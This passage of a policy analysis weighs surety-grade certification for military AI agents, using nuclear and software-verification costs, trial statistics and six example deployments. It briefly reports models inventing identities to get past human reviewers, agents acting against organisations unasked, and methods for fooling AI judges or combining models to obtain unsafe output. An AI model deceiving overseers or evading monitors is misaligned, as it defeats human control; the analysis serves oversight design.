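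The reports could still help officials sort agents better. If a company disclosed that its model had started inventing identities to get past human reviewers, officials could reconsider every deployment of that model whose tier depended on human review. To do this within days, the department would need a list of which model each deployment uses, including deployments built by smaller contractors.

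As reported, the Senate's draft defense authorization bill would put the review of autonomous weapons into law, but it does not rank other military agents by possible harm either. In the commentary with Horowitz, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, urges Congress to use the defense and intelligence bills to make NSPM-11's assurance requirements law and fund independent evaluation.

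## What strict certification costs and how it slows adoption

Independent evaluation takes time as well as money, and few figures for either are published. The best recent example from nuclear certification is the F-35A, the US Air Force's version of the F-35 fighter, which was certified to carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb on October 12, 2023.

### Twelve years for one aircraft and one bomb

Certifying the F-35A to carry a nuclear bomb took "10+ years of intense effort" by 16 government and industry organizations, according to the F-35 program office, quoted in Breaking Defense's *F-35A officially certified to carry nuclear bomb* (2024). No new type of fighter or bomber had gained nuclear status since the early 1990s. The approval covers only one model of bomb and, in the US Air Force, only the F-35As at designated units.

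A U.S. Air Force budget document lists new work on the aircraft's nuclear role in fiscal year 2012, which began in October 2011. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists amounts for that role that add up to about $394 million through fiscal 2023. This total is only a rough guide to the cost of certification, because the amounts from fiscal 2020 onward were plans, the same budget line paid for fitting the bomb to the aircraft, and money from other budgets isn't included. The Federation of American Scientists' *B61-12 Nuclear Bomb Integration On NATO Aircraft To Start In 2015* put the scheduled cost of integrating the bomb on several types of aircraft at more than $1 billion through 2019.

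Certification probably caused only a small part of the twelve-year wait. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Only USAF Making F-35 Dual-Capable*, the general who then ran the F-35 program blamed the wait on the bomb, which engineers had not finished developing. The Air Force's spending fits that explanation. It had planned to spend about $263 million on the nuclear role by the end of fiscal 2016, but a year later it had spent only about $48 million.

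The F-35A completed its last certification flight in September 2021, dropping two test versions of the bomb over Nevada, according to the Arms Control Association's *The F-35A Passes Final Flight Test* (2021). The factory finished the first production bomb two months later, and approval came 25 months after the flight. Two years is therefore a better estimate than twelve of how long certification delayed a nearly finished system, though engineers had done much of the certification work while they waited for the bomb.

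Certification work continues after approval. HigherGov's *F-35 Squadrons*, a summary of the fiscal 2026 budget, still lists software regression tests and updates to the nuclear safety documents.

### Inspectors and medical records

Strict certification also takes up operators' time. In 2014, the secretary of defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces after a series of incidents, including cheating on qualification exams. The two teams interviewed more than a thousand people, according to a Department of Defense summary. A retired general and a retired admiral led the outside review and sent the secretary their report, *Independent Review of the Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (Department of Defense, 2014), that June.

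The reviewers found that a missile wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota went through 32 inspections and practice inspections in 2013. These covered more than 100 days and took up 293 working days of squadron commanders' and more senior officers' time. A Navy missile maintenance unit recorded 100 inspections by outside agencies in a year. A nuclear surety inspection of an Air Force wing could involve 90 inspectors, or 150 in Europe, where inspectors sometimes outnumbered the people doing the work they inspected.

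Assuming each visit lasted a week, a team of 90 that came every two years would spend 45 person-weeks a year on each deployment, or about one full-time job. The department could staff that for ten AI deployments, but it would need about a thousand full-time inspectors for a thousand deployments, not counting the time each unit spent preparing.

The Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons, caused even more complaints. At some units, 40 to 50% of the people assigned to nuclear posts failed to qualify, and each rejection could leave a post empty for another 60 to 90 days. A medical office serving four sites insisted on rereading each newcomer's entire record, which could delay useful work by six to eight weeks. A broken finger or an eye appointment could lead to a suspension, so some conscientious people avoided treatment they needed. Others claimed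 to be stressed to get out of unpleasant duties, which the force called "playing the card."

Much of this burden came from practices that the department no longer required. Its directive on personnel reliability had dropped most of the extra demands, but the reviewers did not find a single commander who had ended them. Most commanders admitted that they kept the old practices as a defense against inspectors. A single inspector could fail a whole wing over one person's mistake, even if it was not critical. The review concluded that demanding perfection in small things creates large risks to the mission.

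An AI certification scheme could decay in the same way even if its rules were short. To prevent this, its designers would have to limit both what a unit must do and what an inspector can fail it for. The 2014 figures may overstate today's burden. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) reports that the department drew 175 recommendations from the two reviews and was still working on them seven years later. An earlier GAO report found that the Joint Staff had changed its inspection procedures in a way that might make them easier on units.

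### The price of proving software correct

The best-documented software case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access). Its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification requires. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that the work took about 25 person-years in total and that repeating it would take fewer than ten. These are early, rounded figures, and a poster on the seL4 mailing list recommends using a 2014 paper instead.

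A presentation by NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, breaks down the total. The team spent 12 person-years verifying the kernel, ten person-years building the mathematical frameworks, and two weeks writing the first version of the code. Testing found 16 bugs. Verification then found about 460 more, 160 in the code and the rest in the design and specification. This is strong evidence that verification finds faults that ordinary testing misses, at least in a small program.

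The proof was also cheaper than its reputation suggests. In microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), one of the developers puts the cost at less than $400 per line of code, excluding one-off tools. A similar kernel without a proof had cost a third to a half as much. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security evaluation standard. At that rate, seL4 would have cost about $8.7 million. The 2009 presentation gives $87 million for the same comparison, so the conventional price is uncertain by a factor of ten.

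These prices can't be scaled up to a large AI model, because nobody can write down exactly what a model that plans air strikes should do, as the seL4 team did for its kernel. But they can be used to estimate the cost of verifying the barriers around a model. At $400 to $1,000 per line, a 2,000-line program that checked every command an agent sent would cost between $800,000 and $2 million to verify. The seL4 kernel could also be part of the barrier. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, includes a proof that the kernel correctly enforces access rights, so a certifier could rely on it to confine an agent, provided the hardware worked and someone had assigned the right permissions.

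### Thirty days for a new model

The Pentagon wants to adopt AI far faster than any of these programs moved. As Kane and Chaudhry describe it, the department's January 2026 *AI Acceleration Strategy* requires it to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements for testing, contracting and hiring unless they are set by law. The board could presumably also waive a certification regime for AI agents if the department created it by instruction. Only a regime set by statute would clearly be exempt. NSPM-11 also favors speed, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum discarded its predecessor's layers of review before deployment.

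Use of generative AI in the department has grown very quickly. GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about 500,000 used it nearly every day. Before the current administration took office, roughly 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a weekly figure higher than Harper's total, so the officials who gave the two figures must have counted different things or used data from different dates.

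Staff have also built many agents. Harper cites an official who put the number at 100,000 earlier in the year. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies* puts it above half a million, but Google sponsored that page and supplies the tool used to build the agents, so it has an interest in a high count. If certifying one agent took ten person-years, certifying 500,000 would take five million. Certifying one in every 10,000 would take 500 person-years, a large but possible program. Most of these agents presumably help with office work and could do little harm.

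The department often misses its own targets even without strict certification. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on August 31, almost nine months after officials said in December 2025 that they would arrive soon. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. A contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the portal. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department also missed a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, although it had a board for removing obstacles. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that the shortage of computing capacity "scares me."

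### How far behind a certified agent would be

Suppose approval takes 18 months and developers replace their best model every four months. Eighteen months is shorter than the wait for approval after the F-35A's last test flight. If certifiers start work on the day a model is released and examine only that version, the agent will be four generations behind by the time they approve it.

It then falls further behind until a successor replaces it. The last column below assumes the same team examines one model at a time and moves to the newest one as soon as it can.

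| Approval time | Generations behind at approval | Generations behind just before the first replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 18 months | 4 | 8 |

The department could instead start a new certification each time a model came out. The agent would then stay four or five generations behind the newest model, but certifiers would always be running four or five examinations at once and would have to finish three a year.

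An old model may be good enough for sorting sensor data, and operators will know its faults better than those of a new one. Age matters much more where an opponent also uses AI. On the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, a single upgrade took a model from always failing to always succeeding. A defensive agent four generations old might face attackers using models four generations ahead of it.

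The delay would be much shorter if certifiers spent their 18 months on the barriers and then gave each new model a two-month check. The agent would be one generation behind for two months out of every four, and up to date for the rest. This works only if the barriers hold however capable the model is. A one-way data link does, but a filter that looks for suspicious commands doesn't and would need a full examination for every new model.

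### When certification pays for itself

The simple rule for when certification is worth its cost can now separate money from delay. Officials should certify a deployment when

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C* + *D*,

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of disaster over the deployment's service life without and with certification, *L* is still the loss, *C* now covers only the cost of certifying and *D* is the adoption penalty, meaning the military value lost because certification delays, narrows or discourages the agent's use.

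An agent might cost $10 million to certify and be worth $5 million a month to its command. If certification delays its use by 18 months, the delay costs $90 million, and the total cost, *C* + *D*, is $100 million. If certification lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000, it is worth that cost only when the disaster would cause more than $100 billion in losses. At an assumed $10 million per life, that is equivalent to 10,000 deaths.

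The table gives the smallest loss that would justify certification at three levels of total cost. The lowest cost is the price of verifying the 2,000-line program, assuming no delay, and the highest is roughly what the Air Force budgeted for the F-35A's nuclear role.

| *C* + *D* | Risk falls by 1 in 100 | Risk falls by 1 in 1,000 | Risk falls by 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |
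| $100 million | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| $400 million | $40 billion | $400 billion | $4 trillion |

A $100 million certification would barely be worth its cost even if it lowered the chance of a $10 billion disaster like NotPetya by 1 percentage point. A $2 million barrier that lowered the chance by 0.1 percentage points would easily be worth it.

In the example, delay accounts for 90% of the cost, so finishing sooner would help far more than paying the certifiers less. Program offices may overstate the cost of delay. If the command could meanwhile use a version with fewer permissions that provided 80% of the value, the adoption penalty would fall from $90 million to $18 million, and the break-even loss would be $28 billion. If a shortage of computers would have held up the agent for 12 of the 18 months anyway, certification is responsible for only six months of delay,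 or $30 million of the penalty.

### What the rule cannot price

The reduction in risk, *p*₀ − *p*₁, is the hardest number to estimate. No realistic set of trials can distinguish a reduction of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000, yet the choice changes the break-even loss tenfold. An official can therefore get the answer they want by choosing the probability that produces it. It would be more honest to calculate how much certification must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If the loss might be $1 trillion and certification costs $100 million, the risk has to fall by only 1 in 10,000 to break even, and reviewers can debate whether that reduction is believable.

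A dollar figure for *L* also makes little sense for some outcomes. An agent that damages another nuclear power's warning systems might cause no direct harm, or it might start a war. When nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the formula's result depends on the analyst's guess. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Much of NotPetya's damage fell on companies in countries that had no part in the conflict, and an American program office would have little reason to include such losses unless required to.

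The adoption penalty can be just as hard to express in money. If a defensive agent would have kept a unit's radios working, soldiers may die because of the delay, and those deaths belong in the calculation as much as deaths from an accident. The penalty is also likely to jump when a war starts, perhaps from $5 million a month in peacetime to far more, and commanders would then press for a waiver. That is a good reason to certify the most dangerous agents before anyone urgently needs them.

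Expected value may also be the wrong standard. People buy fire insurance although the average policy costs more than it pays out, because they could not easily recover from losing a house. A government might reasonably pay more than the formula allows to avoid a disaster it could not reverse.

### Do people avoid systems they don't trust?

The adoption penalty rests on the assumption that certification reduces use, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that too little evaluation can also reduce it. They write that if the department has 30 days to field a model and nobody has worked out how it fails, operators will learn not to trust it and will bypass it. In that case, *D* could be much smaller than program offices expect, or even negative, because certification would increase use.

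The argument is plausible, but Kane and Chaudhry cite no case of operators bypassing an AI system. They do cite a benchmark from early 2025 on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85% of short factual questions, but those rates are weak evidence about the models the department now uses. They also warn that fluent, precise recommendations may lead operators to trust a model too much. People may rely on a model until its mistakes embarrass them and then abandon it, but only abandoning it reduces adoption.

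GenAI.mil is evidence against a strong version of the claim. More than a million people started using it within months, although its models had nothing like surety-grade certification. But asking a chatbot to fill in a travel form carries little risk, and the same people might be much more cautious about an agent that could fire on friendly troops. If the reports of over-reliance on AI are right, the Minab investigation suggests that people can trust it too much even in targeting. Kane and Chaudhry's argument is therefore most likely to hold where operators can see an agent's mistakes and are personally harmed by them.

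People also bypass strict rules. The growth from 80,000 users to 1.7 million suggests that many staff wanted AI tools before the department offered them. Some may have used public chatbots without permission, but the user figures don't show how many. The 2014 review provides better evidence, since it found service members skipping medical care and cheating on exams under strict rules they considered unreasonable.

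If strict certification drives people to unapproved tools, it can increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Take some invented figures. An uncertified agent has an 11 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a certified one has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and an improvised substitute has a 30 in 10,000 chance. If 20% of the work moves to the substitute, the overall chance is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 30 = 6.8 in 10,000.

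Certification now lowers the risk by 4.2 in 10,000 instead of 10, so the break-even loss in the $100 million example rises from $100 billion to about $240 billion. If more than about 35% of the work moves, certification makes a disaster more likely.

This danger is greatest for office tools, because anyone with a phone can open a public chatbot. It is much smaller for an agent that controls a missile launcher, because engineers can build the launcher to reject instructions from any agent without the right credentials. Network agents fall in between, because network administrators often have enough access to run an agent of their own. A command that imposed strict certification on its network agents would therefore also need to check what else was running.

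## The case for a narrow top tier, tested on six deployments

Strict certification is slow and expensive, so the Department of Defense could apply it to only a few AI deployments. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Some military deployments of AI agents could cause catastrophic harm that nobody could reverse.
2. The lighter regimes now in force would not reliably prevent it.
3. Officials can identify these deployments before they enter service.
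4. At least some of these deployments could earn the certificate.
5. Certifying many more deployments would cost more than it saved.

If all five are true, the department should create a small top tier of deployments that need surety-grade certification. The tier would be a ban if no deployment could earn the certificate, and it should be wider if certification took few resources.

The argument also requires a definition of "catastrophic." Suppose officials define it as at least 1,000 deaths, at least $10 billion in damage, or a serious risk of war with a nuclear-armed country. Other figures would be just as defensible and would move some deployments into or out of the tier.

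### Could an agent cause a catastrophe?

No public record shows a military AI agent causing harm on that scale. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* also points out that AI is a support or automation function, not a weapon. That is true of a model on its own, but an agent acts through every system that accepts its commands. The NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage without any AI, and agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests acted against real organizations without being asked to.

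An agent could also set off something far worse than the damage it does directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI with authority to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that help aim conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy could see their loss as a strategic threat, even though the AI has no connection to nuclear weapons and its attack might kill nobody. The scenario shows only that such a disaster is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. That is enough for sorting agents by consequence, because an analyst can write out each step and reviewers can dispute it.

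### Would better versions of the lighter rules be enough?

MIL-STD-882E puts an accident that kills one person in the same top category as one that kills thousands, and the autonomous weapons directive leaves out cyber tools and most agents that only recommend targets. The department could close these gaps by amending both documents, without creating a new regime.

Amending existing rules, for instance by adding a fifth severity category to the accident standard, might well be the easiest way to create a top tier. This would sort deployments better, but someone would still have to add what the lighter regimes lack, such as verifiers from outside the developer's company, checks on the crew and the organization, and regular inspections.

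The rules for retesting would also need to change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of warships. It remembers what it learned on earlier watches and passes on its own inferences together with real observations, so an officer coming on duty may mistake a guess for a sighting. The agent's memory has changed its behavior since the original tests, but current practice does not prompt a retest because the software version is the same.

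Nuclear surety rules would have the same weakness if officials applied them to agents unchanged, because they require a new certification when a system is modified. A top tier for agents would have to treat accumulated memory as a modification, or require operators to erase it at set intervals.

### Can officials spot the dangerous deployments?

An agent's connections can change faster than an official can list them. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, an allied country's agent joins a coalition network, which immediately makes the certified list of connections out of date. Combining systems can also create dangers that tests of each part would miss. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two apparently safe models, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time.

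Officials can handle much of this uncertainty by placing unclear cases in the higher tier and reclassifying deployments when their connections change. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deployments could cause a catastrophe. A screening that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would put about 29 deployments in the top tier. Examiners can then look closely at all 29 and move the 20 or so that don't belong there to a lower tier.

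The deployment the screening missed is harder to deal with. If outside reviewers recheck a random 10% of the lower tiers each year, they will take ten years on average to reach it. Officials can therefore identify most dangerous deployments in advance, but probably not all.

### What testers can show about an agent

Whether an agent could earn the certificate depends on what testers can show about it. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly by American, British and NATO organizations, and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test. They concluded that agents weaken all eight. For example, testers assume that they can specify a system's inputs in advance, but an agent chooses which databases to search. Testers also assume that the system's objective stays fixed. An agent may reorder its priorities as a campaign develops, and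 a sensible adjustment can look the same as a misunderstanding of the commander's intent.

The review concludes that the documented evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Testers could still support narrower claims if some fairly new methods mature. The narrow claims below come from the review, and the broad claims are examples of what the narrow ones would replace.

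| Broad claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|
| The agent gives sound military advice | The agent is fit for one stated role under stated conditions |
| The agent reaches the right answer | Reviewers can recognize an unsafe plan from its steps, even if the final answer looks acceptable |
| The agent will never do anything dangerous | Software checks each high-consequence action against written rules before it takes effect |
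| The agent behaves consistently | Its behavior varies from run to run only within a measured range |

Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from documents and about a dozen interviews, and they tested no agents. They acknowledge that classified programs may already have solved some of them. They also did not assess how well people can supervise an agent, which they call the largest gap. Their review is good evidence about the public record, but it doesn't prove that nobody could support a broad claim.

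Narrow claims don't necessarily rule out strict certification, since nuclear certification also relies on them. For instance, the Air Force limits the chance of an inadvertent prearm signal but does not require proof that a bomber is safe in general.

Testers also need reliable ways to judge an agent's work, and many now use a second AI model to do this. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions the same, which raised the AI judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. A certifier should therefore rely on records of what an agent did, and use an AI judge mainly to find cases for people to examine.

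### Three million trials

Even a narrow claim becomes hard to test if it involves a very low failure rate. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of passing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

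Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the agent fails once, testers need about 4.7 million trials in all.

Officers' time might be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If each simulated trial took an hour, 10,000 copies of the agent could finish three million in under two weeks. The trials would cost about $500 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK institute's hardened network. But if each trial also needed an officer for an hour, to test human approval, the officers would spend about 1,500 working years on them.

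Independence is a harder requirement to meet. Suppose testers write 3,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. If the agent always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario, the three million runs amount to 3,000 independent trials, which can show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Real agents' results vary more within a scenario, but Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors make results look more certain than they are. Early mistakes also carry forward through a long task, and memory can link one run to the next. More simulated runs would not test the agent against tricks that an enemy hasn't invented yet.

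Testing the agent and a barrier around it separately requires far fewer trials. If the agent attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 100 missions, and the barrier lets through fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts, the combined rate is below 1 in a million. Testing this would take about 300 trials for the agent and 30,000 for the barrier, although confidence in the combined rate would be somewhat below 95%. The attempts used to test the barrier must be as clever as the agent's own, so a more capable model would require new test attempts.

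### Would the top tier amount to a ban?

In some deployments, the agent could not earn the certificate today. If an agent could cause a catastrophe and only its training prevents it from doing so, testers have no realistic way to show that the risk is low enough.

A deployment can have a good barrier and still belong in the top tier. A one-way data link removes a danger, while a program that filters commands only makes it rare. A deployment moves to a lower tier only if its barrier removes every catastrophic outcome. Otherwise it stays in the top tier, and its certificate has to show how rare a catastrophe would be. Nuclear weapons are in the same position, because their safety devices make an accidental detonation less likely without reducing the harm it would do.

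The deployments most likely to earn the certificate would therefore have a strong but imperfect barrier, a trained crew and a command that can notice trouble and stop the agent. Officials could also borrow from the nuclear regime, which lets operations continue despite a known weakness once a senior official has accepted the risk. Where testers can't produce the evidence, Richard and colleagues suggest making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and setting an expiry condition. A general might accept the risk of using one version of an agent in one operation for 30 days. To prevent endless renewals, each extension should require new evidence.

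### Why not certify everything?

Under the break-even rule, expensive certification is rarely worthwhile for an agent that could do only modest harm, and the Department of War has a great many such agents. Its *Launch of Agent Designer* announces a tool that lets all 3 million personnel build AI assistants without writing code and share them with their teams. If 1 person in 1,000 built an assistant each year, there would be 3,000 new deployments annually. With a staff of 200 examiners, 20 could work on each of ten deployments, but each examiner would have to handle 15 deployments to cover all 3,000.

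Wide certification could also slow software development for the equipment it covers. A War on the Rocks article predicts that as AI speeds up programming, small uncrewed platforms will improve faster than crewed ones because their assurance processes are less onerous. It recommends giving engineers on crewed platforms an isolated computing environment where they can try new software on live data but can't change the mission systems.

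However, certification may become cheaper. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a new Department of War instruction on military software, directs the services to automate the production of assurance evidence as far as they can. Automation works well for listing software components and scanning code for known flaws, but it helps much less in judging whether a crew is ready or a test scenario is realistic. The instruction also still requires periodic, independent government tests of cyber defenses. If the full cost did fall sharply, the boundary of the top tier should move down.

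### The case for applying established thresholds to every model

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* takes the opposite approach. It argues that critical and defense systems must meet established risk thresholds, including when those systems are foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots). It traces those thresholds to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later on nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, with a design target of 1 per 100 million. He believed that experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave the public's institutions to decide which to accept. The paper accuses AI companies of taking over that decision.

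Its example of established thresholds is the set of safety integrity levels engineers use for protective systems. The last column below applies the formula for failure-free trials to the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Independent trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | About 3,000 |
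| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reaches a similar conclusion in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*. The article argues that if the standards work for the country's "most consequential strategic assets," they should be the baseline for any model in a mission-critical role. It is referring to the autonomous weapons directive, which is much less strict than nuclear surety. It also recommends that officials approve models for specific uses instead of declaring them safe for government in general.

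Neither source recommends surety-grade certification everywhere, and safety integrity levels are themselves tiered. The disagreement is about deployments below the top tier. If officials treated a narrow top tier as permission to relax everything else, thousands of agents that could each kill a few people would enter service on weak evidence. The case for a narrow tier depends on answering this objection, so an agent that takes over a job from conventional software should have to meet the threshold that already applied to that job.

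Many agents do work that no software did before, so no existing threshold applies to them. The paper acknowledges that setting new ones can take years or decades, and the department will not wait that long. The paper also rejects human performance as a benchmark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a reason for caution, but if officers misidentify 4% of targets and an agent misidentifies 2%, the agent would fall short of level 2 even though using it might save lives. The comparison would favor the agent only if its mistakes were no more harmful than the officers' and no more likely to repeat across many units.

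Later evidence weakens one of the paper's supporting claims, that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data. In 2026, models broke into the UK institute's hardened network. The paper's main argument still holds, because greater skill doesn't make a model reliable.

### Six deployments

Suppose the department had three tiers. The bottom tier would require ordinary testing and network authorization. The middle tier would add an outside evaluation and a test of how well human supervisors catch errors. The top tier would require surety-grade certification.

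| Deployment | Tier | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Bottom | It can change other systems, or other agents act on what it writes |
| Agent Network | Middle, for now | An agent can order a strike, or reviewers can't keep up |
| Network defense agent | Middle | It can cut off a whole command or a nuclear warning system |
| Offensive cyber agent | Top | A barrier that it can't alter keeps it to approved machines |
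| Nuclear staff agent | Top for warning, middle for planning | Leaders gain or lose independent information and the time to use it |
| Coding agent | Middle, while its code follows the weapon's own rules | It can install code that nobody independent has checked |

The office assistant is the easiest deployment to classify. People use Agent Designer to write after-action reports, turn images into memos and analyze financial data, and a person can read and correct the result. Sharing needs the most attention, because one faulty assistant can spread through a team within a day. If a targeting agent began to read those after-action reports, an error in a report could contribute to a strike.

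Agent Network is harder to classify. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced it on June 25, 2026, in partnership with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. MeriTalk reports that the agents will also support "predictive targeting." The department promises rigorous testing and says the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets."

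That promise describes the agents' intended use, but their tier depends on what their permissions would let them do. The project builds on the Palantir technology behind Maven. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a Maven user can pick a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike in one interface. Public sources do not show whether an agent could also order a strike. If one could, Agent Network would belong in the top tier.

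The number of targets matters too. Stanley (2026) credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling the roughly 13,000 strikes on Iran. If 1% of that many strikes were mistakes and each mistake killed ten people, about 1,300 people would die, which is above the threshold for a catastrophe. A command can stop after the first few mistakes, but only if someone notices them. The middle tier is therefore right for Agent Network only if its reviewers have independent information and have shown in tests that they catch errors at a wartime pace.

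The Army's planned team of defensive agents belongs in the middle tier as a group, because most of the damage they could do would be to the Army's own network, and limiting how fast they can make changes would help contain it. But an agent that could cut off a whole command or a system that carries nuclear warnings belongs in the top tier.

The offensive hacking agent is the clearest candidate for the top tier. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents showing that the Army is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries. If such an agent could move between machines on its own, nobody could say in advance where its effects would end. An adversary might also find it in a network that serves nuclear forces. The agent could be certified for operations against a fixed list of machines, but for open-ended missions, requiring top-tier certification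 would currently amount to a ban.

### Nuclear planning and warning

Nuclear command already uses AI, but so far only in limited ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes mostly narrow tools for jobs such as detecting launches and predicting equipment failures. One system merges data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches for attacks on North America. Planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can predict and verify, so an agent based on a language model would be a sharp departure.

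Lin gives six conditions that make an AI application in this field less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- Evaluators can compare it with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system works without it.
- Independent safeguards can prevent the worst results of a failure.

Lin suggests that an application makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets. But counting conditions could mislead an official who is assigning tiers, because an application might meet four of them and still be able to start a nuclear war. Tier assignments should depend most on the size of the possible consequences and the independent safeguards against them.

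An agent that helps plan cruise missile routes months before any conflict meets several of the conditions. Staff have time to check its work and can measure whether a route is good. As long as someone compares the plan with an order from another source, the agent can stay in the middle tier, and the Air Force's exclusion for mission planning software remains reasonable.

An agent that tells leaders whether an attack is under way meets few of them. Leaders may have only minutes to decide, and nobody can be certain of the right answer in time. In November 1979, a training tape loaded into an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything a real attack would show. Recognizing the mistake required information from outside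 the sensor data. Such an agent belongs in the top tier even if it has no connection to a weapon.

Promises to keep a person in control can still allow automation of the information behind a president's nuclear decision. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has pledged to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. Lin points out that a fully automated chain from the sensors to a final recommendation could satisfy such a pledge, and the president would have nothing to compare the recommendation with. A policy statement that Congress adopted for fiscal 2025 is narrower, because it protects "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision but doesn't mention the warning that leads to it.

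The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes stricter oversight for warning and decision support than for work such as modeling how warheads age. Evaluators would test AI tools with real operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the tools and their users. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply the framework. The tests are well chosen because they examine the person and the agent together. But Strategic Command would also be the main user of these tools, so a strict regime would need a verifier outside its chain of command.

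### Agents that write weapon software

A coding agent affects a weapon only through the code it produces, and people can examine that code before anyone installs it. Harper reports that the September 2026 software instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must go through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. Developers remain fully accountable for the result. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so officials could find the affected software if a model turned out to insert flaws.

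Under these rules, the coding agent can stay in the middle tier, but its code must meet whatever standard the weapon requires. If software affects a critical signal in a nuclear weapon, an independent organization must examine it line by line. The instruction also requires critical software to be protected according to its function in the system.

Other parts of the instruction could weaken this arrangement. It calls for continuous testing, "not final gates," and for delegating decisions to the lowest practical level. That makes sense for most software, which engineers can correct after release, but surety-grade certification needs a final gate because approval has to come before use. The Air Force already bars continuous delivery for nuclear critical software, and any other weapon in the top tier would need the same exception.

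A program could also have too few reviewers. If an agent writes 10,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer can read 1,000, the program needs ten reviewers for each agent. An office with only two would have to slow the agent down, skip most of the code or let another AI model review it. If that model came from the same family as the one that wrote the code, it might overlook the same flaws. The check would no longer be independent, so the agent should move up to the tier of the weapon whose software it writes.
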